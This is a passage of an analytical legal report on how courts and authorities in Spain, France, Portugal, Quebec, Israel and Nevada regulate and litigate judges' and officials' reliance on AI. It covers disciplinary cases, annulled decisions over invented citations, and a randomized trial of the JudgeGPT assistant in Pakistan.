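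The decree doesn't define validation, so a judge who signs a draft without reading it has formally validated it, as in Kazakhstan. But the rule that drafts appear only on request is an improvement, because a Spanish judge can form an opinion before asking for a draft, while a Kazakh judge receives the draft along with the case.

For both kinds of act, Article 58 requires the criteria for decisions to be public and objective, and the system to record the decisions taken. The decree allows, but doesn't require, a national technical committee to audit the software and its source code.

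### Whether an automated act may use AI

Many Spanish lawyers treat automation and artificial intelligence as the same thing. In *Una cartografía de las actuaciones procesales automatizadas*, Julià-Pijoan (2026) argues that Article 56 allows only rule-based systems. He points out that the article on assisted acts mentions data and algorithms, whereas the article on automated acts refers to a suitably programmed system. That last phrase comes from a 2007 law, which predates today's AI. Machine-learning systems aren't programmed in this sense, because they learn patterns from examples.

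The General Council of the Judiciary (CGPJ), which governs Spain's judges, takes a different view in the preamble to its *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). It reads Article 35 of the same decree as providing for AI techniques in producing automated acts as well as assisted ones, so the wording alone doesn't settle the matter.

Julià-Pijoan's better argument rests on the duty to trace and justify every automated act. A court that can't reconstruct how its software reached a result can't comply with that duty, whatever the drafters intended. This would exclude many machine-learning systems, although a court could perhaps still use AI for a limited step, such as identifying the type of document filed, if fixed rules then determined the outcome.

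If he is right, automated acts fall outside the EU's AI Act, and Spain's AI supervision agency has no responsibility for them either. He proposes extending the agency's powers to these systems. He also wants the authorities to publish the documentation for each tool and consult the CGPJ, prosecutors, lawyers and academics before putting it into service. He notes that the justice ministry does not currently publish such documentation for all the robots it is developing.

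The ministry is working to automate procedures including payment orders, pardons and passengers' claims against airlines. For payment orders, Julià-Pijoan thinks software could check whether the application concerns a money debt that is due and comes with the required documents. If so, the demand for payment could follow within moments. He considers this checking rather than interpreting, because each requirement is either met or not.

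That is convincing for an unpaid invoice between two companies, but less so for a consumer loan. In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), a Spanish payment-order case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a court must be able to examine on its own initiative whether an interest clause is unfair, even if the consumer hasn't objected. Deciding whether a clause is unfair takes legal judgement, so software that checked only for a signed contract and an unpaid balance would miss an unfair one. Administrative courts would have the same difficulty even with a filing deadline, if the claimant says that the authority's letter never arrived.

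### What the instruction lets judges do

Spain's General Council of the Judiciary (CGPJ) adopted its instruction on judges' use of AI on 28 January 2026, and it took effect when it was published two days later. It applies to judges in all courts, who may use only AI systems provided by the justice authorities or the CGPJ. The CGPJ must audit the systems the authorities provide. This audit is an important safeguard in administrative courts, because otherwise the state would supply the judge's tools without an outside check.

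With these systems, judges may:

- search for legislation, case law and legal writing, and retrieve earlier documents in a case
- analyse, classify and organise the information in a case file
- prepare outlines, summaries and internal working drafts, as long as these don't decide anything or replace the judge's own writing of the ruling
- get help with organisational tasks

Separate conditions apply to draft rulings. The judge must personally review and validate the draft, completely and critically, and remains solely responsible for the result. As in the decree, the system may produce a draft only when the judge wants one, and the judge must be free to change it entirely.

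The rule that a working draft must not replace the judge's own writing is hard to reconcile with the separate rule that lets a judge start from a machine-written ruling. The CGPJ presumably means that a draft becomes the judge's own text once the judge has reviewed it thoroughly. But a judge with many rulings due soon may review the wording thoroughly without going back to the case file.

The distinction will soon matter more because, according to the instruction's preamble, Spanish justice authorities are developing several projects to draft judgments with AI, including one for the commercial courts.

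The instruction also provides that AI drafts never count as automated decisions. This can't settle the matter under the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice looked at how heavily banks relied on Schufa's credit score, and a Spanish council can't change that test by relabelling the drafts. The provision is accurate for drafts that a judge has really reviewed, but for an unread draft it would only conceal how heavily the judge relied on the AI.

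Judges may not delegate the decision, the assessment of evidence or the interpretation of the law to AI. They also may not use it to profile people, predict their behaviour or process specially protected personal data, unless the law expressly authorises this. The restriction on sensitive data affects many administrative cases. A judge who wants AI to summarise an asylum seeker's political history or a disabled claimant's medical reports would first have to find a legal basis for doing so.

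Judges also may not use results that influence their freedom of judgement "directly or indirectly". This rule is almost impossible to follow literally, because any useful summary influences its reader, if only by putting some facts first. A rule about when to consult the software would be easier to obey and to check.

Judges may use outside tools such as ChatGPT to prepare or study, for example to translate a foreign article, if all the information comes from open sources. They may never enter information from a case.

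The instruction sets no penalties of its own and refers to the Organic Law of the Judiciary, which contains the disciplinary rules for judges. Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano (2026), in *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial*, a bulletin from a Spanish judges' association, discuss how hard the line between help and delegation may be to see in practice. Montalbán Losada, a judge, is concerned that help from a machine could turn into delegation without the judge noticing. Piñeiro Vilas argues that judicial independence should include "cognitive independence", the ability to form one's own opinion. Disciplinary rules are poorly suited to protecting this ability, because a judge who doesn't notice that she has delegated a decision doesn't know there is anything to hide or report.

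### The magistrate who forgot to delete his prompts

Spain's first disciplinary case about an AI-written judgment became public in April 2026. A magistrate at a provincial court had to write the ruling in a civil appeal that he had already discussed with the other judges on the panel. When he gave them his text to sign, they found parts of a conversation with ChatGPT in it. They told the president of the court, who informed the CGPJ.

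The leftover passages showed that ChatGPT had mentioned a court's refusal to admit a piece of evidence, and that the magistrate had asked which evidence and where this information came from. He had also asked for a version that was "a bit longer". According to El Español's *Primer expediente a un juez por hacer una sentencia con IA* (2026), the CGPJ's disciplinary prosecutor concluded from the exchange about evidence that he had uploaded the entire case file. The magistrate said he had only wanted to improve the wording of a ruling he had already written. The prosecutor didn't believe him, because the request for a longer text suggested that ChatGPT was writing the ruling.

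The prosecutor accused the judge of two offences. The first was "inexcusable ignorance" of a judge's duties, for having ChatGPT write the ruling. This is a very serious offence, and the prosecutor proposed 15 days' suspension without pay. The second was disclosing confidential information, for which he proposed a fine, reported as 1,000 euros by El Español and 501 euros by El País in *El Poder Judicial sanciona a un juez por usar Chat GPT* (2026).

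On 27 April the disciplinary committee fined the magistrate 1,000 euros for the disclosure and rejected the more serious charge by six votes to one. El Español's *El primer expediente a un juez por usar IA en una sentencia* (2026) reports that the majority found it unproven that ChatGPT had written the judgment. The panel had already agreed on the outcome and the legal grounds, so the committee found that the magistrate had used AI as an aid, not a substitute. The dissenting member wanted the full penalty. The public prosecution service had seen no offence and asked the committee to close the case.

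The majority's reasoning is defensible. If three judges have already decided who wins and why, software that writes up their reasons has less influence on the outcome than software that drafts a ruling before anyone has considered the case. But the losing party has to challenge those written reasons on appeal. The magistrate's question about the refused evidence also suggests that he was learning something about the file from ChatGPT after the panel had deliberated.

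The fine was for the upload, so it would not deter a judge from doing the same with an officially supplied tool. Using that tool would involve no improper disclosure, and the CGPJ would have to prove that the judge had failed to review the draft. In the present case, it could not prove delegation even though it had part of the conversation.

The case also came to light only because the magistrate forgot to delete his prompts and his colleagues read the draft before signing it. Many administrative cases in Spain go to a single judge, whose text no colleague has to sign. If that judge deleted the prompts, the parties would probably never find out that AI had been used.

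### The French charter

The French charter of December 2025 comes from the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, which also manages the lower ones. The charter covers judges and all other staff at the Conseil d'État, the administrative tribunals and courts of appeal, the national asylum court and the tribunal for parking charges.

These courts have a strong reason to look for faster methods. New cases in the administrative tribunals rose 44%, from 257,000 in 2023 to 370,000 in the latest twelve months, while judgments rose 15% in a year. The periods differ, so the figures don't show exactly how fast the backlog is growing, but the courts would need large time savings to keep pace with new cases.

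The charter nevertheless excludes every use that the AI Act classes as high-risk. AI may not establish or assess facts, interpret a legal rule or a precedent, apply a rule to a case, carry out legal reasoning or propose an outcome. These limits apply to both the courts' own software and outside tools. Spain allows AI to draft judgments under certain conditions, but France does not allow this for now.

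The Conseil d'État decided not to block public chatbots on work computers and to trust its staff to use them responsibly. Its main restriction is on sharing confidential information with public chatbots, because it considers this roughly equivalent to publishing the information on the internet. The same limits apply to subscription tools from legal publishers.

| Task | Rule in the French charter |
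|---|---|
| Summarise or translate a public document | Allowed |
| Find the amendment that introduced a provision | Allowed, and easy to check |
| Search for case law on a topic | Allowed if the user checks every result by another means |
| Reuse AI text in a note for colleagues | Allowed, but the author answers for every error and omission |
| Summarise a case file with an outside tool | Forbidden |
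| Compare medical experts' reports with an outside tool | Forbidden |
| Correct the spelling of a draft ruling with an outside tool | Forbidden |
| Propose how to decide a case | Forbidden with any tool |

Removing names from a draft ruling does not make it safe to upload, because other details may still identify the people involved. A judge therefore can't use ChatGPT to tidy up a ruling on a patient's claim against a hospital, even after replacing the patient's name with an initial.

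Under the advice on legal research, the user must check that each decision exists and holds what the AI claims, and then that the search hasn't missed the most important ruling. AI tools often give a leading judgment of the Conseil d'État the same weight as a minor decision by a lower court. They may also import ideas from English or American law, because much of their training material comes from those countries.

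The charter also addresses anchoring, the tendency to stick with the first answer one sees. It advises staff to think about a question before they ask the AI, because this makes it easier to disagree with the answer. This is more practical than Spain's ban on any direct or indirect influence, because judges can follow it. However, the advice isn't binding, and nobody checks whether judges thought first.

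The courts' own projects are modest and concern removing names from published decisions and improving legal research. Later tools might help schedule hearings, identify related cases or prepare certificates confirming that nobody has appealed. The Conseil d'État has promised to build only tools that do preparatory work and don't affect the outcome of a case, and to preserve its staff's ability to work without them.

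None of this is nearly enough to absorb a 44% rise in cases, because judges spend much of their time reading files and writing rulings, tasks for which the charter bars AI. The policy protects litigants from invented facts and missing documents, but they will wait longer unless the courts get more judges or find other ways to save time. Overworked judges will also be tempted to use the chatbots anyway, because the tools remain accessible and can summarize a file in seconds.

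One objection is that the charter treats asylum appeals and parking charges alike, although a secure internal tool could probably help with simple parking cases at little risk. The Conseil d'État calls the charter a first version and may add more detailed rules for internal systems, so it could later treat the two kinds of case differently.

### The ethics board's unanswered question

Before the Conseil d'État adopted the charter, its vice-president asked the administrative judiciary's ethics board, the Collège de déontologie de la juridiction administrative, for an opinion on the draft. The board's *Avis n° 2025-5 du 29 octobre 2025* (2025) confirms that a judge may not delegate the choice of a decision to AI, even in part. The judge must also remain free to depart from precedent. A tool that summarises past rulings could make that harder, because it favours what courts have done before.

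The board's main criticism was about transparency. The draft covered it only briefly, and only for software that the courts might develop themselves, not for the outside chatbots that staff could already use. The board asked whether the courts should tell litigants that AI had helped with their case, either through a general notice or case by case. It also asked whether judges should tell one another when they had used AI to work on a file.

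The second idea, telling the other judges on the panel about AI use, deserves more attention than it has received. In a French administrative court, one judge usually studies the file in depth and writes a note for the panel. If that judge used a chatbot to write the note's overview of the case law, the other judges have good reason to check it. Telling them would not reveal the panel's discussions to anyone outside the panel.

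French judges must keep their deliberations secret, which complicates informing litigants about the use of AI. The Collège de déontologie de la juridiction administrative notes that this secrecy also covers preparatory notes, and that the courts would have to reconcile it with giving outsiders access to a system's documentation. Telling litigants that the judge used AI to search for precedents would reveal very little, but publishing the prompts might reveal which argument the judge found difficult.

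The final charter does not answer either question. The courts promise to publish a list of the systems they have developed, with each system's purpose and the human checks on it. Third parties must also be able to obtain documentation on these systems. If the courts use AI for letters, emails or certificates in the future, they should tell the recipient how they used it and that a human checked the text. The charter does not provide for a similar notice in judgments.

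French authorities face a stricter disclosure rule than the courts that review them. When an authority bases an individual decision on an algorithm, it must state this explicitly in the decision. A mother who challenges an algorithmic calculation of her benefits may therefore learn from the authority's letter that it used software, but not that her judge used a chatbot to look up the case law. The difference is partly justified because the algorithm may have determined the amount, while the chatbot was only supposed to find sources. That justification no longer applies if the judge relied on those sources without opening them.

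### Portugal

Portugal's charter dates from March 2025, nine months before the French one. It sets ethical rules on AI for the administrative and tax courts, so it too addresses judges who decide disputes with the state.

A charter of ethics guides judges' conduct, but it doesn't normally give the losing party a separate ground of appeal. A Portuguese litigant who suspects that AI influenced the judgment in her case would therefore also need to rely on procedural law, the constitution or EU law. The European Convention's right to a fair hearing and the GDPR's rule on automated decisions don't help a company that disputes an ordinary tax assessment. Its most useful protection may therefore be the right to a reasoned judgment and an appeal.

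### How a litigant would find out

Suppose a woman with a spinal injury sues an authority that has refused her a disabled parking permit. The judge uses AI to summarise the file, and the summary leaves out the second of two medical reports. She loses, and the judgment doesn't mention that report.

In Spain, the judge could lawfully have made this summary with an officially supplied tool, if the law authorised the tool to process health data. The instruction doesn't require him to tell her. It refers to transparency as a principle of data protection, and the 2023 decree requires the system to keep records, but neither specifies when or how she can see what the software produced. In France, uploading her file to an outside chatbot would break the charter. She would be no more likely to find out, because a judge who broke the rule would be unlikely to disclose it and the courts' published list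 covers only their own systems.

A Portuguese claimant has the same EU rights as claimants in Spain and France. The AI Act's right to an explanation could in principle reveal the AI summary, but perhaps not before December 2027, and only if the claimant thinks to ask. For now, a litigant in any of the three countries is most likely to discover a judge's use of AI through a slip, as the Spanish panel did, or because the judge chooses to disclose it. British guidance also leaves disclosure to the judge.

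She may not need to know whether a machine or a tired judge made the error. She can appeal because the judgment ignored an important report or cited an invented precedent, which she can expose by looking it up. An appeal court will usually care more about the error than about who or what caused it.

Disclosing the use of AI is more useful where the error is hard to see. If the judgment mentions the second medical report but describes it wrongly, the claimant may assume that the judge read it and found it unconvincing. A note that AI had summarised the medical evidence would give her a reason to compare the description with the report. It would also support a different argument on appeal, that no judge had considered the evidence. To prove this, she would need the AI summary or a record of which documents the judge opened.

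A complaint about the judge would help her less. The Spanish magistrate was fined, but disciplinary proceedings decide whether a judge behaved properly, not whether the losing party should have won. They also require evidence that a litigant seldom has. El Derecho's *Uso indebido de la IA en resoluciones judiciales y actos procesales*, a discussion among legal contributors, covers the lack of a clear procedural framework for such cases. A statute could fill the gap by stating when undisclosed or unreviewed use of AI invalidates a judgment.

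People affected by automated acts in Spain are better off, at least on paper, because the courts must be able to identify those acts and the criteria must be public. Julià-Pijoan wants the courts also to tell these people that an act was automated. He also argues for a right to human review that would let them challenge the design of the software as well as the result. The café owner could then argue that the program counts deadlines wrongly for everyone, not only that it miscounted hers.

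He cites a Supreme Court judgment of 11 September 2025 as particularly important for transparency. After years of litigation, it gave Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, access to the source code of BOSCO, a program that determines who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Few people who lose the discount could sustain such a case themselves, but once a group like Civio has the code, its findings can help all of them.

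Julià-Pijoan warns of an "illusion of control" if courts hand over masses of technical documents that no lawyer can understand, and prefers less information, as long as it is precise enough to support a challenge. For an AI-assisted judgment, that could be two sentences naming the tool and the task, with the AI's summary or draft kept on file for the appeal court. A standard notice on every judgment that the court "may use AI" would be easier to introduce, but the woman with the missing medical report would learn nothing from it about her own case.

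## Court rulings on decisions that AI wrote in Quebec, Israel and the United States

In 2026 courts in Quebec, Israel and Nevada heard complaints that an arbitrator, a city and a family judge had left decisions to AI. None of the rulings is about an administrative court, but the arbitrator and the city were both dealing with claims against public authorities. Administrative courts will face the same question of what a losing party can do if the person whom the law appointed to decide didn't actually decide.

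### Five sources that did not exist

The Centre de Santé Osman, a care home in Montreal, signed agreements with the local public health authority in August 2019, but its first resident arrived only in July 2022. The home claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars for the time in between. The authority, now part of Santé Québec, gave its final refusal in November 2021. Under a national agreement between the health minister and the association that represents such homes, the home had 90 days to dispute the refusal in writing. The association sent a notice in August 2024. The two sides had to choose an arbitrator from a list of ten. The arbitrator heard them for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the notice was late.

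In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitral award. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), it is the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

*An Algorithm Is Not an Arbitrator*, an account by the law firm Gluckstein, describes how the claimants' lawyers looked up the arbitrator's sources and repeatedly failed to find them. The arbitrator's own reasoning relied on one scholarly article and four decisions. Nobody could find the article, and the reference numbers of three decisions led to unrelated cases. SOQUIJ, Quebec's legal information service, confirmed that the fourth decision, which supposedly upheld a 30-day deadline in a contract, did not exist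 either. A real decision with a similar number concerned a 30-day deadline in the labour code. Mayer Brown's statement that AI had invented every legal citation is slightly too broad, because the award also cited cases when summarizing the parties' arguments, and the court did not find that those were false.

Santé Québec objected that the court needed an expert witness to conclude that AI was involved. Sheehan replied that the claimants only had to show that AI was more likely than not involved, and that the false references were enough evidence.

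### The rule against sub-delegation

A person to whom the law gives a power must normally exercise it personally. Lawyers know this rule by the Latin maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, meaning that a delegate cannot delegate. Mondaq explains how Canadian courts apply it:

1. They ask whether the task requires significant discretion or independent judgement. An official may pass on a purely administrative task, but the rule covers discretionary decisions and rulings on disputes.
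2. If the rule covers the task, they presume that the official may not pass it on. A statute can expressly or implicitly allow it.
3. Even if a statute allows it, they check that standards, rules or conditions limit what the recipient of the power may do.

An arbitrator's assistant may therefore book the hearing room but may not decide whether the care home's notice was late. A legislature that wants software to decide fixed fees can authorise it at the second step. A rule-based program can meet the third step because its conditions are written in advance, but a language model would have more difficulty because its operator can't be sure that it will follow instructions in every case.

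The Quebec Superior Court gave several grounds for treating the writing of reasons as part of deciding, even if an arbitrator says he made up his mind at the hearing and only needed someone to put it into words. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already observed that people who try to justify a first impression in writing often discover that it was wrong. If AI writes the justification, the decision-maker loses that chance to change his mind. The parties had also chosen this particular arbitrator, and he had a duty to keep his deliberations secret, which meant not discussing the case with third parties while he was considering it. Sheehan added that entering details of a case into an AI tool may itself break that duty.

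### Where the court drew the line

The court accepted that decision-makers may consult colleagues and use researchers, clerks, help with translation and citations, and notes from the parties' lawyers. Other people may also help with the drafting, as long as the decision-maker remains responsible for the text and nobody else takes over writing the reasons.

Mondaq reads the judgment as a ban on delegating the drafting to AI, but Sheehan was more cautious. He wrote that an award would not necessarily fail because it contained wrong citations or because the arbitrator had used AI as a drafting tool. The outcome could be different if the use was minimal or concerned a less important issue. Whether AI use is acceptable therefore depends on whether the decision-maker controls the text, and a decision-maker can lose that control by using AI for research as well as for drafting.

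The false citations show that the arbitrator didn't check his sources. Sheehan drew the more serious inference that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and abandoned his role of reviewing the result. This inference is reasonable because every source behind the arbitrator's own reasoning was false. But the arbitrator might instead have reached his conclusion himself and then asked a chatbot for cases to support it. That would have been careless, but he would not have delegated the decision.

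A Quebec court can annul an award for a breach of procedure only if the breach is significant. The court weighs how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process and how far it affected the outcome. Sheehan thought the breach had probably had an important effect, because a closer look at the cases might have led the arbitrator to reconsider. But he rejected the claimants' argument that the 90-day limit was unlawful. The Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar clause in a construction contract, which required notice within 120 days, so a genuine precedent supported the arbitrator's conclusion. The court gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, who may well dismiss the claim again.

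It is unclear how far the ruling applies to administrative courts. A court asked to annul an award can't reconsider the merits, even if the result is "surprising, or even legally tenuous", as the Quebec Superior Court put it, quoting an earlier case. Sheehan left open whether a judge hearing an appeal or a judicial review might uphold a reasonable decision despite such a breach. Upholding a bound decision would spare everyone a second procedure with the same outcome, but upholding a discretionary one would be hard to defend, because the claimant was entitled to have a person choose among the lawful outcomes and didn't get that.

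The judgment doesn't discourage all use of AI by tribunals. *You Couldn't Make it Up*, a post about the case on the Canadian blog Administrative Law Matters, recalls its author's earlier argument that language models could help tribunals give clearer and better-justified reasons than people write unaided. The author had also warned that a lazy decision-maker might let the model decide.

### The circular that the ministry had never heard of

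The Israeli case concerned a boy in special education whose parents are separated. He spends eight days of every fortnight with his mother and six with his father. In 2023 the father moved to a flat six or seven kilometres from the boy's school and asked the city of Ramat Gan to provide transport from there. The city agreed but later stopped the transport, saying that the mother had custody.

In April 2025 the father tried again through a lawyer. The city refused, quoting three sections of an Education Ministry circular about children whose parents live apart and citing three court rulings. The lawyer couldn't find the circular, so he asked the ministry for a copy. The ministry replied that it didn't know of any such document and sent him the real transport rules, which did not contain the quotations. The lawyer asked the city to explain and received no answer.

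The father went to court, and the parties settled in July 2025. The city agreed to provide transport from his address without accepting that the boy had a right to it. The lower court refused to award the father his costs, so the appeal concerned only those costs. Three judges of the Israeli Supreme Court unanimously ruled in his favour in *Appeal Petition/Administrative Claim 63194-08-25 Nevo Ben Cohen v. Ramat Gan Municipality* (2026). Barnea Jaffa Lande's *Have You Been Using AI Without Verifying?*, a law firm's summary, describes the city's refusal as a violation of the child's right to transport, but the court never decided whether he had that right.

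The city had continued to cite false sources in its defence. When it opposed the father's request for costs, it quoted a 1993 Supreme Court ruling that does not exist. Justice Noam Sohlberg then asked it specifically to respond to the complaint about AI. In its reply, the city cited a real ruling but gave the wrong date and attributed to it a principle that it doesn't contain. The city argued that any wrong quotation was merely technical because its legal position was sound.

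The Israeli Supreme Court ordered the municipality to pay 30,000 shekels, about 9,600 dollars (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *Israeli Supreme Court Punishes Municipality’s Reckless Use of AI*). Barnea Jaffa Lande report that earlier sanctions for false AI citations ranged from a few hundred to a few thousand shekels. The amount is small for a city, but it gives a citizen's lawyer some reason to pursue such a case after the city has settled.

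### People who never challenge the refusal

Sohlberg considered the refusal letter worse than the false citations in court. In a lawsuit, the other side's lawyer will probably notice an invented ruling, and if not, the judge may. Someone who receives an official letter at home has neither safeguard. The Israeli Supreme Court expected that most people could not question a decision that appears to rest on proper legal sources, so they would accept it without knowing the authority had wronged them, and that those with the least knowledge and money would suffer most.

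Even the father made no progress until he had a lawyer. Under Robodebt, which operated on a much larger scale, few people took wrong decisions to a tribunal. A detailed AI-written refusal may deter even more people from challenging it than the terse Hungarian refusals, because it seems to answer their questions.

According to Sohlberg, a refusal based mostly on invented sources hardly fulfils the duty to give reasons. It is also likely to be arbitrary, because an authority that relies blindly on AI has in substance exercised no discretion. In Australia's *Pintarich* case, there was no decision because no human had reached a conclusion. Sohlberg's approach is better for the citizen because it treats the refusal as a defective decision, which the citizen can challenge.

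He saw nothing wrong with officials using AI to form or write a decision if they check both the substance and the reasons. But he wrote that as long as the systems remain unreliable, an authority may not base a decision solely or almost solely on their unchecked output, especially if the decision has a real effect on someone.

law.co.il's *Israeli Supreme Court Imposes Duties on Organizations Using AI* (2026) presents these remarks as new legal duties. Sohlberg himself called them initial insights and said that an appeal about costs was not the place for a full discussion. Lower courts will probably take them seriously, but no Israeli court has yet had to decide in this case whether an AI-written refusal is void.

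### Why a human check may not be enough

Justice Gila Kanfi-Steinitz agreed with Sohlberg and wrote in a separate opinion that AI could improve public services and save money. But according to the Israeli news site newsru.co.il, she warned that an authority that delegates decisions to AI may in some cases unlawfully give up its power, which puts the validity of the decision in doubt.

In her view, a formal requirement for human oversight does not solve this problem. People must be involved from the design and training of the system onwards, and someone competent must check the substance of what it produces.

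If a clerk in Ramat Gan had read the letter to the father, corrected a spelling mistake and signed it, a human would have been involved, but the letter would still have gone out with the invented circular in it. To meet Steinitz's standard, the clerk would have to know the transport rules well enough to question a circular she had never seen, have time to look it up, and be free to grant the request if the rules allowed it.

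A city that uses an ordinary chatbot can't take part in its training, so it can't fully meet this standard. It can still restrict the tool to a library of genuine circulars and test it on old requests before using it for new ones. Those steps would probably have prevented the invented circular. But they wouldn't stop the tool from misapplying a real circular, and a reviewer who had found that all the sources were genuine might be less likely to check for that error.

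### The judge whom a litigant could not sue

T. Matthew Phillips, a party to family proceedings in Nevada, sued the judge, Mari Parlade, in federal court. He claimed that she had relied wholly on AI, "without any discretionary human thought" (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*). FindLaw reports that he also accused her of not reviewing the result. He argued that if she had, she would have seen that he met the disputed legal requirement.

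American judges are immune from lawsuits over their judicial acts, even if they act wrongly or maliciously. The leading case is *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), in which the US Supreme Court protected a judge who had approved the sterilisation of a 15-year-old girl without a hearing. The only exceptions are when the act was not judicial or the judge had no jurisdiction at all. Phillips argued that both exceptions applied, because a machine's ruling was not a judge's act and lay outside the judge's jurisdiction.

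Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the lawsuit in August 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* lists four factors that courts consider when deciding whether an act is judicial: whether it is a normal part of a judge's job, whether it took place in chambers, whether it concerned a case before the judge and whether the judge was acting in an official capacity. Issuing a ruling in a pending case is a normal part of the job. Phillips didn't claim that anything had happened outside chambers, and he cited no law to support his argument about jurisdiction.

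Judicial immunity depends on the kind of act, not on how the judge performed it. Phillips's objection has some force, because immunity exists to let judges exercise their judgement without fear, and he alleges that the judge exercised none. But if that allegation alone removed immunity, any losing party could make it, and the judge would have to reveal her deliberations to disprove it.

Navarro did not decide whether Parlade had used AI or whether a judge may leave a ruling to it. She also did not reach the *Rooker-Feldman* doctrine, which stops lower federal courts from acting as appeal courts over state judgments and might have been another obstacle. The case was a weak test of the principle, since a magistrate judge had recommended dismissing it and declaring Phillips a vexatious litigant, someone who abuses the courts with repeated lawsuits.

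According to Tom's Hardware, which relies on the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, a litigant can still appeal in the state courts, seek other legal remedies or file a disciplinary complaint. An appeal is the most useful because it can change the outcome, but the appellant will usually have to show an error in the ruling. A disciplinary complaint normally leaves the ruling in place, and the Spanish case showed that delegation to AI is hard to prove even with part of the judge's chat.

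### When every citation is real

In all three cases, the complaint began after a party or its lawyers checked the ruling. The lawyers in Montreal looked up the citations, the Israeli father's lawyer asked the ministry for the circular, and Phillips compared the ruling with the requirement he believed he had met. Phillips had the weakest evidence, because the accounts of his case mention no invented source and a judge working without AI could also have overlooked that a party had met a requirement.

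As AI tools become better at citing real sources, false citations will expose fewer decision-makers who let AI decide their cases. The Quebec arbitrator's award would probably have survived if he had spent half an hour replacing the false cases with the real construction precedent. A tribunal member could upload a disability file to an AI tool that searches a database of genuine cases, ask it who should win and sign the ruling it produces. No person would have decided the case, but the claimant's lawyer would find every citation correct and would have less evidence of the delegation than the claimants had in Quebec.

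A ruling may still contain clues that AI wrote it. For example, it may ignore the claimant's main argument or misdescribe a witness's evidence. But overworked people make these mistakes too, and a language model can easily produce a paragraph on every argument. A bland style is even weaker evidence, since courts have always reused standard wording.

Records of how the ruling came about would be more informative. If the tribunal member noted her provisional view before asking for a draft, the note would be good evidence that she decided the case herself. A log like the Kazakh courts' digital trail could show that she signed the ruling within minutes of receiving the draft. A long interval would prove little, because the draft may have sat unread on her computer.

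A party would have difficulty obtaining these records from a court because deliberations are secret. The Quebec court gave this secrecy as a reason against delegating, but it also protects a judge who has delegated. One solution would be to let the appeal court inspect the record privately and tell the parties only whether it shows that the judge considered the case.

Evidence is easier to get from an authority, because the official who decided can make a statement. Canada's Federal Court has rejected several complaints that immigration officers relied on Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that displays applicants' information. Santé Québec cited two of these rulings in its defence. Sheehan replied that they didn't help Santé Québec, because the evidence in those cases showed that an officer had made the decision. The immigration department says that Chinook contains no AI and that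 officers always review the full application.

The authority holds nearly all of this evidence, so it would be fair to make it show who considered the case once a claimant has pointed to a specific sign that nobody did, such as an invented source or a report that the official signed within minutes. An honest authority that kept proper records could do this with little effort. Most claimants would have no such sign to point to, so authorities and courts would also need to check a random sample of rulings themselves. A supervisor could choose a few recent rulings and ask each decision-maker to explain, without looking at the text, why the claimant lost.

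## Experiments with AI assistants and AI judges

The courts in Quebec, Israel and Nevada had to infer from the finished text alone whether a person had made the decision. Researchers can learn more, because they can give software to some judges and not to others, and they can sometimes read what judges type into it. Most of the evidence comes from general trial courts in Pakistan and Quebec and from criminal courts in the United States. Some of it applies fairly well to administrative courts, but the most quoted figure, a 6.3% rise in closed cases, is among the harder findings to apply there.

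### A chatbot for Pakistan's trial judges

Pakistan has 2.26 million pending cases and fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) ran an experiment with the country's judiciary, which they report in *Courts of Tomorrow*. They built JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, and connected it to 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes. When a judge asks a question, a search engine picks the ten best-matching passages, and the model answers with footnotes that the judge can open. Unlike Nevada's appeals tool, JudgeGPT has only the case information that the judge enters.

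The 1,559 judges who took part were volunteers and make up about half of Pakistan's trial judges. The researchers divided them into groups at random.

| Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Training period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 487 | Yes | How to use the tool | March–April 2024 |
| 492 | Yes | How to use the tool | September–October 2024 |
| 218 | Yes | How to use the tool | February–April 2025 |
| 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general | February–April 2025 |
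| 182 | No | Technology and law in general | February–April 2025 |

The course on JudgeGPT consisted of six 90-minute evening classes on Zoom. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting, and learned to check the tool's answers against the sources. The general course covered topics such as machine learning and bias, but not how to use JudgeGPT.

This difference in training had a large effect on how much judges used the tool. Compared with the group that had no access, judges who learned to use the tool logged in about 56 more times and sent about 212 more prompts. Those who got the tool with only the general course logged in about 10 more times and sent 25 more prompts. This is the experiment's most solid result, because the platform recorded the logins and the courses were assigned at random. It probably holds for administrative judges too, so a ministry that buys licences for a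 whole court and sends round a manual is unlikely to see much use.

Before the experiment, only about a quarter of the judges knew any language model. By the follow-up survey, 55% of the judges in the other group called themselves frequent users of generative AI, presumably of public chatbots, even though they hadn't been given JudgeGPT.

### What the 6.3% rests on

The researchers compared districts rather than trained and untrained judges, because Pakistan's courts publish the number of closed cases only by district. In the median district, about 20% of judges had received the tool and the course in March 2024. Such a district closed an estimated 1,848 more cases in 2024 than a district where no judges had received them, or 6.3% of the average district's total of about 29,200. The estimate stayed positive when the researchers left out any one region, and it passed several other statistical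 checks.

This figure is still much less certain than the login figures. It covers 2024, but the judges who took the general course without the tool didn't start until February 2025. No group in 2024 therefore had a course without AI, and some of the gain may come from the course itself, the certificate, or the ambition to be among the top 1% invited to a symposium in Zurich. A district's exposure also seems to depend on how many of its judges signed up early, which was not randomly assigned, although Mehmood and colleagues found that districts with different exposure looked similar beforehand. In the other direction, the second wave of judges got the tool in autumn 2024, which would have narrowed the gap between districts and hidden part of any real effect.

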